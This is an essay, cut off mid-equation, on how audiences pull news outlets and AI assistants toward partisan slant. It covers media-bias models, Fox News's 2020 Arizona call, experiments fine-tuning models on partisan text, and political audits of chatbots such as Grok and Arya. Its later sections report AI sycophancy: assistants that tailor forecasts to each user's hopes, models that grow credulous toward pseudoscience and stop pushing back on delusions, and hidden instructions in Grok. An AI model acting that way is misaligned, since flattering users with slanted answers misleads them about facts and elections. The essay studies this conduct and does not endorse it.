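Readers in the model want to see their beliefs confirmed, and their beliefs are not quite the same as their hopes. If Democratic readers were pessimistic about their party's chances, their newspaper would be pessimistic too. The model produces partisan optimism only because most partisans expect their own side to win.

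### When readers only want the truth

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) showed that slant can arise even if readers care only about accuracy. A reader who cannot check a report judges the outlet partly by how plausible the report seems, and reports that match her existing beliefs seem more plausible to her.

Suppose that a Democrat gives her candidate a 70% chance of winning. Half of all outlets are excellent and always know who will win. The other half are ordinary, and their data point to the right winner 75% of the time. She does not know which kind she is reading. From her point of view, an excellent outlet will predict a Democratic win with probability 0.7, and an honest ordinary one with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the outlet is excellent is then

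- after it predicts a win: 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6) = 54%
- after it predicts a loss: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4) = 43%

She started at 50%, so good news raised her trust in the outlet and bad news lowered it, even though she did not want to be flattered.

An ordinary outlet can exploit this by sometimes predicting a win when its data point to a loss. If readers never learn the result, the outlet keeps doing so until it predicts wins as often as an excellent outlet would, because at that point neither prediction improves its reputation. In 100 such races, the reader expects an ordinary outlet's data to show 60 wins and an excellent outlet to predict 70. The ordinary outlet therefore turns 10 of its 40 losses into wins. In general, if the reader's prior is θ and the data are right with probability π, the share of unwelcome findings that the outlet reverses is

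(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

This share rises as readers become surer of themselves and falls as the outlet's data improve.

The incentive changes if readers find out who won, because an excellent outlet is never wrong, so a single miss shows that an outlet is ordinary. Suppose an ordinary outlet had no view of the race beforehand and its data point to a loss, so it thinks a loss is 75% likely. Its reputation is the probability the reader assigns to its being excellent. If readers expect honest reports, the outlet can expect the following reputation.

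| What the outlet predicts | If the reader never learns the result | If the reader learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| A loss, as its data suggest | 43% | 43% on average |
| A win | 54% | 14% on average |

If income rises in proportion to reputation, an outlet earns more by predicting a win than by being honest only when the reader has less than about a 28% chance of learning the result. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict little slant in forecasts of weather, sport or share prices, and more in reports from a foreign war or debates about tax policy, where the truth comes out late or never.

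Almost everyone hears an election result within days, but a wrong forecast hurts a source only if its audience accepts the result, remembers the forecast and holds the error against the source. If those chances were 90%, 50% and 50%, the effective chance of feedback would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 23%, which is too low to keep the outlet in the example honest.

Probabilities are also harder to prove wrong than predictions of a winner. If a podcaster gives his side a 65% chance in every race when the evidence supports 50%, a listener would need the results of about 45 independent races to clearly distinguish the error from luck. Few listeners keep such records, and races held on the same day are far from independent.

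### Readers and owners of newspapers

In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro tested whether readers or owners have more influence on a newspaper's slant. They measured slant by comparing the newspaper's wording with that of members of Congress. In 2005, for example, congressional Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper gets a more Republican score if its news pages use more of the phrases Republicans favour.

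Across 429 daily newspapers with a clear local market, the politics of potential readers explained about 20% of the variation in slant. The owner's identity explained about 4%, which was not statistically significant. Newspapers with the same owner differed according to the politics of their local markets. Within a single metropolitan area, newspapers with a more Republican slant sold relatively better in the more Republican zip codes, so owners had a financial reason to match their readers. On average, the slant was close to the most profitable level.

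To check whether newspapers shape their readers' politics instead, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance, which predicts political views but is unlikely to depend on what the newspaper prints. The relationship remained. They also found little sign that journalists' politics explain much of the variation. This is good evidence that newspapers respond to demand, and it weakens the case for owner bias. But most of the variation remains unexplained, and the study measured wording in the news pages, not forecasts.

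Online outlets can respond to readers much more precisely than print newspapers could. *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, a research review by Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), explains that a website can track which articles each reader opens, whereas a newspaper publisher once knew only how many copies it sold. The review cites a study of the 100 most visited US news sites in 2019, in which only about 33% of the variation in slant was between outlets and the other 67% was between articles from the same outlet. A site can therefore learn which slant its readers prefer on each topic, without taking the same slant on every topic.

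### Fox News and the Arizona call

On the night of 3 November 2020, Fox News became the first outlet to project that Biden would win Arizona. Officials were still counting the votes, so this was a forecast, and it was correct. The voting-machine company Dominion later sued Fox for broadcasting false claims that its machines had changed votes, and its lawyers obtained many of the network's internal messages. Dominion (2023) quotes them at length in its brief.

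The audience reacted immediately. Fox's chief White House correspondent reported that viewers were chanting against the network, which he had never heard before. On 7 November, the head of corporate communications wrote that "our viewers left this week after AZ". The network's president soon told colleagues that Fox was on a "war footing" with Newsmax, a smaller channel further to the right. According to Nielsen ratings reported by Fortune (2023), Fox fell from first to third among the news networks between the election and Biden's inauguration.

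Fox's behaviour then changed. It projected Biden's overall victory on 7 November, but by Dominion's account it deliberately waited for other networks to go first. The next day, a Fox host interviewed Sidney Powell, a lawyer who claimed that Dominion's software had helped steal the election. On 9 November, chief executive Suzanne Scott discussed with Lachlan Murdoch how to show viewers that the network heard and respected them. When the reporter Kristen Fisher fact-checked a press conference by Powell and Rudy Giuliani, her boss told her to do a better job of "respecting our audience".

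The messages are unusually useful because they show what people at Fox believed. Tucker Carlson, one of its most popular hosts, told colleagues that Powell was lying. On air, he said that she had provided no evidence but that he hoped she would. Rupert Murdoch, the controlling owner, privately called the press conference crazy. In January he passed on a suggestion that the main hosts say Biden had won, and Scott wrote to a colleague that they had to be careful not to anger the viewers. Fear of losing the audience explains this exchange more easily than sincere belief or the owner's politics.

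Dominion chose these messages to win a lawsuit. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Fox accused Dominion of cherry-picking quotes and taking them out of context. According to the Media Law Resource Center's *Dominion v Fox* (2023), the court ruled that the statements about Dominion were false, but left open whether Fox had knowingly or recklessly broadcast falsehoods. Fox settled for $787.5 million before a jury could decide. The ratings also have more than one explanation, since some disappointed viewers may have stopped watching the news altogether.

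In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, outlets lose their reputation when they are shown to be wrong. Viewers turned against Fox after its Arizona call even though the call was right, and the official count did not restore its reputation because many viewers rejected the count. The model also predicts that rivals will expose an outlet's errors, but Newsmax attracted viewers by offering them a more welcome story, as Mullainathan and Shleifer would expect. Newsmax has since sued Fox. OPB's *In a brawl over right-wing TV, Newsmax sues Fox News* (2025) describes Newsmax's allegation that Fox began tracking its guests and topics after noticing that viewers were leaving.

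Most of the false claims were about votes already cast, so they were not forecasts. The clearest effects on forecasting were the anger at the Arizona call and the delay in calling the election. Fox never changed a projection to please its viewers. MPR News' *Fox News' defense in defamation suit invokes debunked election-fraud claims* (2023) notes that the Murdochs refused to reverse the Arizona call despite intense pressure from Trump.

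### When the outcome is soon known

Weather forecasters come closest to the ideal in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, since anyone can see the next day whether it rained. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite studies which found that when forecasters gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 20% of the time. But few people take sides about rain, and many plan around the forecast, so accuracy would be valuable even if forecasters had no concern for their reputations.

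Football is a better test because most fans expect their own team to win, so a sports editor could please them by agreeing. Gentzkow and Shapiro examined the *New York Times* sports editors' picks from 1994 to 2000, allowing for the betting line in each game. The editors picked the New York Giants more often than the average team and the New York Jets less often, with no overall favouritism toward the local teams. In similar data from the *Boston Globe*, six experts favoured the New England Patriots more than the average team, but favoured some other teams even more. These forecasts were made for audiences with strong hopes, but were much less optimistic than fans' expectations. However, *Times* readers live all over the country, and people read sports pages for much more than predictions.

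Stock analysts have a conflict of interest because they need information from the managers of the companies they cover, who like optimistic forecasts. Lim (2001) found that analysts' earnings forecasts were more optimistic for smaller companies and for those with volatile earnings, and attributed this to analysts seeking access to managers. Gentzkow and Shapiro, who discuss Lim's work, suggest that volatility also makes an inflated forecast harder to detect. Both could be true, since analysts may inflate forecasts to please managers and do so more when the inflation is harder to detect. Other studies found that the optimism shrinks as the earnings announcement approaches, and Lim found less of it where more analysts cover the same company.

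Managers reward the analysts, while investors bear the cost of a bad forecast. A campaign that releases its own polls is in a similar position, because it wants to encourage donors and volunteers. According to the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, polls released by partisan sponsors have tended to overstate the sponsor's candidate by roughly five points. This can happen even when the pollsters are honest. In a close race, a candidate's lead in a poll of 600 people has a standard error of about 4 points. If a campaign conducts three sound polls of that size and releases only the most favorable, that poll will overstate the lead by about 3.5 points on average.

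In 2012, many Republicans wanted a reason to disbelieve the polls that showed Obama ahead of Romney. Dean Chambers, a conservative blogger, gave them one on his website, UnSkewedPolls. He argued that pollsters were interviewing too many Democrats, and he recalculated their results with a larger share of Republicans.

| | Share of voters in the poll | Share after adjustment | Support for Obama | Support for Romney |
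|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 38% | 34% | 92% | 7% |
| Republicans | 30% | 36% | 6% | 93% |
| Independents | 32% | 30% | 45% | 50% |

The original poll puts Obama ahead by 51% to 47%. After the adjustment for party identification, the same answers put Romney ahead by 51% to 47%. The method fails because party identification is an attitude that shifts with the political mood, so a pollster cannot safely set its levels in advance. In the exit polls that November, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 38% to 32%, and Obama won by about four points.

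Chambers admitted that his critics had been right about the polls, but he soon started another website alleging that fraud had decided the election. Dick Morris, a commentator who had predicted a Romney landslide on Fox, said he had felt a duty to speak up when Romney's supporters were losing hope. Fox let his contract lapse a few months later, but he eventually got a programme on Newsmax. Chambers may have been sincere throughout, so his case is clearer evidence of demand for hopeful forecasts than of audience capture. Morris's badly wrong forecast did hurt his career, but another outlet and its audience were willing to overlook it.

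### Creators and their audiences

YouTubers and podcasters see likes, views and comments within minutes, and many have no editor to shield them from the reaction. *Audience in the Loop* (2026) describes how makers of micro-dramas, which are very short serials for social media, consult charts of popular series before writing, use platform data to evaluate scripts, and read comments for viewers' emotional reactions. This feedback influences the story, the pacing and how a series makes money. Micro-dramas are entertainment, but political commentators have access to similar data.

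Munger's *The YouTube Apparatus* applies the idea to politics, arguing that audiences and creators radicalise each other through rapid feedback. Its fifteen years of data suggest that some types of creator respond to their audiences much more than others. Munger deliberately describes patterns without trying to establish causes, so the data cannot settle who influenced whom. A smaller project, *Audience Capture* (2024), compares the transcripts and titles of Dave Rubin's political talk show with viewers' comments. This can show whether the two moved together, but a popular host also shapes commenters' views.

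The best recent evidence on timing suggests that creators lead and their audiences follow. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later. They also analysed the roughly 617,000 videos that 338 of the respondents watched between the two surveys. Fifty-two of these viewers had become markedly more willing to support illegal or violent action for their views, while 286 had changed little. Channels that were especially popular with those 52 viewers used about 40% more angry language.

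Chandio and Nithyanand then examined whether changes in what channels produced came before or after changes in what people watched. Changes in production mostly came first. The exception was anger in the more extreme group, where the influence ran in both directions. This result counts against the idea that audiences routinely steer creators, but it does not rule out capture, because a creator who learned years ago what his viewers enjoy can anticipate their tastes without new pressure from them. The exception fits the view that the most intense audiences have the most influence. The researchers measured the language of videos, so they cannot show whether anyone's election forecasts changed.

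### Audiences that accepted bad news

Some sources have told partisans what they did not want to hear and kept them as customers. Shortly before the 2020 election, a Fox poll showed Biden leading Trump by 52% to 44%. In 2012, Fox's analysts projected that Obama had won Ohio, and with it the presidency, and stood by the projection when the Republican strategist Karl Rove objected on air. Neither the poll nor the projection led to a revolt like the one over Arizona. Viewers may accept an unwelcome poll more easily because they can still hope it is wrong, and by the time Fox called Ohio, other networks were reporting the same result.

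FiveThirtyEight had a largely liberal readership in 2016, but its final forecast gave Clinton only a 71% chance of winning the presidency, while the *Huffington Post* gave her 98%. A *Huffington Post* editor accused FiveThirtyEight's founder, Nate Silver, of skewing the polls toward Trump, but the site remained popular for years. It had built its reputation on numerical forecasts, and readers came for them. A talk show that makes an occasional prediction has much less to lose by being wrong.

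Many people also say they prefer neutral sources. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a survey in which Americans rated AI models' answers to contentious political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Republicans liked Republican-slanted answers more than Democrats did, and Democrats preferred Democratic-slanted ones. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. People may see an answer as unslanted because they agree with it. Respondents were also rating political answers rather than forecasts, and they weren't deciding whether to cancel a subscription.

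Audiences reward agreement often enough to matter, but the size of the reward varies a great deal. It is largest when a committed audience can switch to a more agreeable source, and smallest when people come for accurate predictions and check them. There is also much stronger evidence that audiences influence slant than that they influence forecasts. Newspapers clearly match their wording to their readers, but the *Times* sports editors mostly avoided flattering theirs.

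### From news outlets to assistants

Companies that make AI assistants share some of the incentives of a news outlet. They want people to keep using the product, and many users pay a monthly subscription that they can cancel. The companies also collect ratings of individual answers, which they can use to train the assistant. The users who rate answers may not be typical, which is also a problem for an outlet that listens to its loudest viewers.

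Subscriptions might make the pressure weaker than on a site that depends on clicks. Capozza and colleagues cite a model in which a platform financed only by advertising has more reason to supply harmful content, because it earns money from attention even when users regret the time they spent. Subscribers must be satisfied enough to renew. But a pleasing forecast before an election can help keep them subscribed, and if it proves wrong, they may blame the polls.

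An assistant can also write a separate answer for each user, which no newspaper could do. Capozza and colleagues distinguish between choosing which articles a reader sees, changing how they are presented, and rewriting the text itself for that reader. Generative AI makes such rewriting easy, which removes a protection against slant that exists in both economic models. Mullainathan and Shleifer's single newspaper reports the tie because it has to sell the same edition to Democrats and Republicans. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, an outlet with equal numbers of readers on both sides reports honestly because a slanted report gains trust with one group and loses it with the other. An assistant that answers each user separately does not face this trade-off.

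Assistants also lack a public record of their predictions. Anyone could see that Fox had called Arizona, or compare FiveThirtyEight's 71% with the *Huffington Post*'s 98%. An assistant gives its forecasts in private conversations, where rivals and journalists cannot find the errors. A user can look through her own old chats, but she is unlikely to have asked about the 45 races it would take to notice a 15-point bias. If an assistant told Ohio's Democrats that their Senate candidate had a 58% chance of winning and told the state's Republicans that the chance was 46%, few users would see both numbers.

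## Training a model on a community's text

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If the examples come from a political forum, the model gets better at predicting what the forum's members write, including what they write about who will win.

Suppose that thousands of posts on a Democratic forum begin "Our Senate candidate will", and that 90% of them continue with "win" and 10% with "lose". If the model gives "win" a probability of p and "lose" the rest, its average penalty during training is

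−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

This penalty is smallest when p = 0.9. If a model gave each word 50% because the polls showed a tie, its penalty would be 0.69 instead of 0.33, so training would push p toward 0.9. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it scores predictions of the next word in a post and doesn't use the election result.

Posts can also be more one-sided than the beliefs of the people who write them. If every member thinks the candidate has a 60% chance, and each member posts the outcome that seems likelier, every post will predict a win. A model trained on those posts would predict a win almost every time, even though nobody on the forum is certain.

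The same model might answer quite differently if asked for a percentage. Forum posts seldom contain percentages, so the answer would depend more on what the model learned before fine-tuning, from sources such as polling analysis and forecasting sites. Fine-tuning can make the model less likely to use that information, but does not erase it.

*Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) notes that models trained on a community's text absorb what the community pays attention to and what it leaves out, along with its attitudes. If a forum's members rarely mention bad polls, a model trained on their posts will probably rarely mention them either.

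### Models of Republican and Democratic Twitter

An early test of this idea used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. They inferred each user's party from the politicians that user followed. The tweets ended on 10 April 2020, the day a national survey began asking Americans to rate 30 public figures and groups from 0 to 100.

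The researchers had each model complete phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and used another program to classify the results as positive, neutral or negative. They predicted that the party whose model was more positive about a person or group would rate that person or group higher in the survey. These predictions were right for 97% of the 30 people and groups, averaged over five runs. Always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%. Classifying the real tweets that mentioned each name scored 93%, so the language models added only about one correct answer in 30.

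The models also reproduced some of the disagreement within each party. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero" (10.4%). The Republican model's was "liar" (3.0%), but it also gave "hero" a probability of 2.1%.

Jiang and colleagues measured attitudes and did not test forecasts, but their results suggest that how warmly a model rates a candidate would be a poor predictor of whether that candidate wins. Both models rated Andrew Yang highly, although he had dropped out of the Democratic presidential race in February 2020 after weak results. The researchers thought his score probably reflected the kind of people who use Twitter. The Republican model was also more negative overall. Text made up largely of complaints could make a model's output negative even if the people complaining expect to win.

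In one check, about two-thirds of the tweets the models generated also appeared in the training data. To forecast a new race, a model would have to apply the community's outlook to candidates it had never read about, not just repeat old posts.

In 2024, the *New York Times* built chatbots from millions of posts on Reddit and on Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. The newspaper, as quoted by Nieman Lab, said the chatbots developed "a variety of liberal and conservative viewpoints". This again shows that training a model on a community's text can give the model that community's opinions.

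### Partisans' estimates of facts

Estimates of facts are closer to forecasts, because they are numbers that can be wrong. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) uses eight factual questions from a 2019 experiment by Becker, Porter and Centola with 1,120 Republicans and Democrats. One was what the US unemployment rate was at the end of Obama's presidency. Members of both parties guessed too high, and Republicans guessed higher than Democrats.

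Chuang and colleagues measured partisan bias as the gap between the two parties' average answers, as a percentage of the correct answer. The bias is positive if the gap runs in the same direction as among people. For example, when the correct unemployment rate is 4.9%, a bias of 20 means the Republican estimate is about one percentage point higher than the Democratic one.

The researchers first asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to play partisans, but this reproduced partisans' errors poorly. Real people showed a bias of 33. When the researchers told the model only to be a typical Democrat or Republican, its bias was between −22 and −25, which is in the wrong direction. When they gave it detailed biographies, with a job, a home town and hobbies, its bias was in the right direction but only 3 to 5.

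Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained one copy of the model on Democrats' answers to four of the questions and another on Republicans' answers. They then tested both copies on those four questions and on the four they had held out.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan bias, training questions | −26.7 | 28.5 | 43.8 |
| Partisan bias, held-out questions | 2.2 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
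| Held-out answers discarded as unrealistic | 0% | 29.9% | 8.6% |

The change on the training questions is large, but the models were trained on partisans' answers to those questions and may simply have memorized them. The held-out questions test whether the models learned an outlook they can apply to new questions, as forecasting would require. At first sight, they did so almost perfectly, with a bias of 17.9 compared with 17.7 among people.

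That match is much weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers discarded almost a third of the models' held-out answers as unrealistic, and they expected a partisan gap on only two of the four questions, about unemployment and taxes. On the unemployment question, up to 85% of answers were negative, which is impossible. The models had apparently confused it with a similar question in the training data about the *change* in unemployment, to which many people had correctly given a negative answer. The unemployment comparison, one of the two useful ones, may therefore depend on a small minority of the answers, and the training data also covered that topic.

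In the same experiment, the models, like the people in the original study, saw the average estimate of others in their own party and could then revise their answers. On the held-out questions, the average error fell by 14 points for the fine-tuned models and by 12 for people. Hearing only from one's own side therefore does not always make estimates worse, at least when the information is a numerical average, though a forum's most popular posts may be much less useful.

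### A few hundred answers about economics

A company can change a model's politics without millions of partisan tweets. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had Claude Opus 4 answer each of 200 economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced standpoint. On the best way to raise taxes, for example, the right-leaning answer favoured taxing consumption, while the left-leaning one favoured taxing capital gains and wealth. All the answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

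Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked each copy about subjects the training data did not cover, such as criminal justice, the environment and holidays. Another model scored the slant of each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The average answer moved 0.186 to the right after right-leaning training and 0.168 to the left after left-leaning training. Answers to questions with no obvious political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

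The researchers also made smaller datasets that a business might use. For one, they gave left-leaning and right-leaning answers to 62 questions about topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts. Another contained 50 answers about workplace policy, with an emphasis on diversity and inclusion.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift on unrelated topics |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
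| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Workplace policy | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

The business advice produced 78% of the full leftward effect and 73% of the full rightward effect, and the workplace answers produced 90% of the leftward effect. A developer might not notice these effects, because all these models scored within one percentage point of the original on a standard mathematics test.

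Three other AI judges agreed closely with the original scores, but the shifts were smaller in other tests. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, the average answer moved only 0.04 to the right or 0.09 to the left. On an existing set of opinion-survey questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved slightly in the expected directions, from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

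### Why narrow training can spread

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person. Small hints about the author can add up quickly. If a conservative is only 1.1 times as likely as a liberal to write each of 200 answers, and the hints are independent, together they favour a conservative author by 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million to one. Fine-tuning does not carry out this calculation, but it combines many small changes to the model in the same direction.

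Some evidence suggests that models represent partisan identity in a form that could spread across topics. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a single direction that separates the parties in the numbers Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, computes internally as it processes text. For a random pair of tweets, one from each party, the Republican tweet lies closer to the Republican end of this direction 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing the component along this direction while the model was writing changed its output. Tam did not test whether fine-tuning acts on the same direction, and Graham and colleagues leave the cause of their effect open.

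If the model infers an author, examples in a prompt should have some of the same effect as training. Graham and colleagues tested this by giving the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers in its instructions. On new economics questions, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning had. On other subjects, the shift was usually in the same direction but much smaller, and the right-leaning examples had little effect. A campaign that only writes standing instructions might therefore change an assistant's answers on fewer topics than one that trains it. But the comparison was uneven, because fine-tuning used 200 examples and the prompt only five.

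Training on the balanced data also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The original model may have leaned left, or the supposedly balanced answers may have leaned right. Either way, an untuned model is not a reliable baseline, which is a good reason to measure drift by comparing two tuned models with each other.

When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant conversation, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, which remained statistically significant in all ten main categories. The right-leaning model's shift remained significant in only two. These neutral examples contain no hints about the author's politics, so they should not weaken the inference in the 190-million-to-one calculation. Since they did reduce the shift, that calculation is at best part of the explanation.

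The tone of training text can change the substance of what a model says. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on accurate food-safety answers written in the style of a wellness magazine. On health questions, the model became much more sympathetic to pseudoscience, with its credulity score rising from 0.10 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions. Training on a cheerful partisan forum might similarly make a model more hopeful, even if every fact in the posts were correct. However, the experiment measured agreement with false beliefs and did not test probability estimates.

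### The sports-team experiment

Training a model on a narrow topic does not always shift its politics in the expected direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model on about 100 examples each. Every example asked for the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal states and the other teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

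Tuning changed both models' answers to nine political questions, mostly in the same way. The original model rated support for the US immigration enforcement agency ICE at 5 out of 9, while both tuned models often gave 0. Both tuned models' answers also favored the right to bear arms more than the original's did, and neither model's answers became clearly liberal or conservative.

Some of the changes may have been noise. When Terry asked the models to explain their ratings, their answers were often contradictory or nonsensical, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The training may also have led the models to state opinions of any kind, since the original model's usual answer was that it had none.

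Graham and colleagues did find the expected shifts with musical taste, which seems no more political than sport, but their musical answers included reasons. In the right-leaning set, these included that country music had storytelling that felt real and that children needed songs without filthy lyrics. Readers can infer much less about someone's outlook from a team name alone. A community's posts are more like the musical answers, because people usually argue for what they like.

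Terry's result also shows why a change from the original model does not by itself establish drift. If an assistant for Democrats and an assistant for Republicans both become 10 points more confident that the Democrat will win, the drift between them is unchanged.

### Chatbots for political audiences

Some companies sell chatbots to people who want an alternative to what they see as liberal AI. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, offers one called Arya, which it describes as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". If tuning reliably gave a model its audience's politics, Arya should argue like a conservative.

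In 2026, the *Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk has promoted as an opponent of "woke" AI, gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them.

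An earlier test found almost the opposite for Arya. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes how researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in late 2025. Arya was the most conservative chatbot on one quiz and fell in the furthest-right category on the other. It rated Republicans at 70 out of 100 and Democrats at 20. But it changed its answer to 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them.

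The two results may both be right. A quiz asks the model to choose a position from a list, while the *Post* looked at the arguments it wrote. Tuning could change which position a model chooses without changing the arguments it produces most easily. Gab may also have changed Arya between the tests. According to the Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, Gab has not explained how it trained or tuned the model, so outsiders cannot check. A WIRED report reproduced on downes.ca describes standing instructions that Arya listed when prompted, so Gab seems to have relied at least partly on instructions.

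Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, shows that the choice of sources can have little effect on a chatbot's answers. Brookings found that it relied on the search company Perplexity and cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative. Its answers still scored as left-leaning on both quizzes. Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question, so they may not have influenced the answers much.

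Grok's history is better documented. Free Systems describes a study in which Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. According to Stanford GSB, more than 10,000 people in the study rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Musk had already been trying to change Grok. In July 2025, Grok's answer for the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix, and the next day a new version's answer was low birth rates.

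Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely explanation for such changes. It cites a *New York Times* comparison in which Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half the questions between May and July 2025. But in Brookings' own test, Grok scored further right than before on one quiz and as an "establishment liberal" on the other. The *Post* found that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Musk's public views, but leaned left on many other subjects.

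This patchy result is very different from the broad shifts that Graham and colleagues produced with 200 answers. Commercial models go through much more training on other material, which could keep the effect of any one adjustment narrow. Developers may also target particular answers that embarrass them. Another reason, The Decoder suggests, is that Grok probably learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their output.

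A later version of Grok gave much more partisan advice. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US races. It asked about each race three times and told the models to name one candidate. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that when the models named a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 answers (92%) and GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%). Both models often refused to choose, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question.

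Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT recommended the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok recommended the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Few of those candidates had a realistic chance of winning, so the recommendations were clearly not forecasts.

It is also unclear how much of Grok's choice came from training, because search results and hidden instructions could also have contributed. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of its answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. When Convovo turned off the search tool and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers noticed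 extra instructions hidden from users in some of Grok's requests.

### From opinions to forecasts

There is strong evidence that training can transfer a community's opinions, although the commercial chatbots show that attempts can fail or have only patchy effects. For estimates of facts, there is one small experiment with an old model, which shows that a model can learn partisans' answers to particular questions but provides little evidence that the bias carries over to new ones. None of these studies asked a tuned model to forecast an event, so the third premise has much better support for slant than for anything resembling a probability.

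A company can evidently build systems that forecast well while its chatbot gives slanted answers to other questions. xAI, which develops Grok, built one of the systems that matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026. This is some reason to doubt that a slanted model must also forecast badly, but the system may differ from the Grok models in the political tests, and a good average score could hide bias on a few partisan questions.

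A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a model whose training data ended before an election and fine-tune one copy on posts from a Democratic forum and another on posts from a Republican one. As in *CommunityLM*, every post would have to predate the outcome. The researchers could then ask both copies to name the winner and give a percentage, first without evidence and then with the same polls. The experiment with partisans' factual estimates suggests including races that the forums never discussed and reporting how many answers were unusable.

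Such a test should also include races that one forum's members expected their own party to lose, to separate what they expect from what they want. A party's supporters can become pessimistic after a scandal or a run of bad polls, and an assistant trained on their posts from those weeks might underestimate the party's chances.

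## Assistants that adapt to the individual user

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use a general one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, rather than one built for their party. Personalization could still give the Ohio volunteer an optimistic forecast without anyone training a Democratic model, if the assistant tends to agree with its users and has some sign of what she hopes for.

Several research groups tested political personalization in 2026. They measured models' stated opinions, the slant of their answers and the sources they cited, but not their forecasts. The results range from a near-complete reversal of a model's apparent politics to a shift readers would hardly notice.

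### How ratings can reward agreement

A company usually trains an assistant partly on human ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and the company trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they will prefer. The assistant then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Raters like accurate and clear answers, but they may also like answers that agree with them. If they do, training rewards agreement too. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, give this as the usual explanation for sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, cite earlier work in which evaluators tended to prefer agreement.

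A small preference can have a large effect. In the standard method, the odds that raters prefer answer A to answer B depend on the difference between the two rewards:

odds = e^(r_A − r_B)

Suppose that two answers are equally accurate and raters choose the more agreeable one 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the difference in reward is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The company then trains the assistant to earn high rewards without moving too far from the original model. Ideally, this multiplies the original odds of the agreeable answer by

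e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

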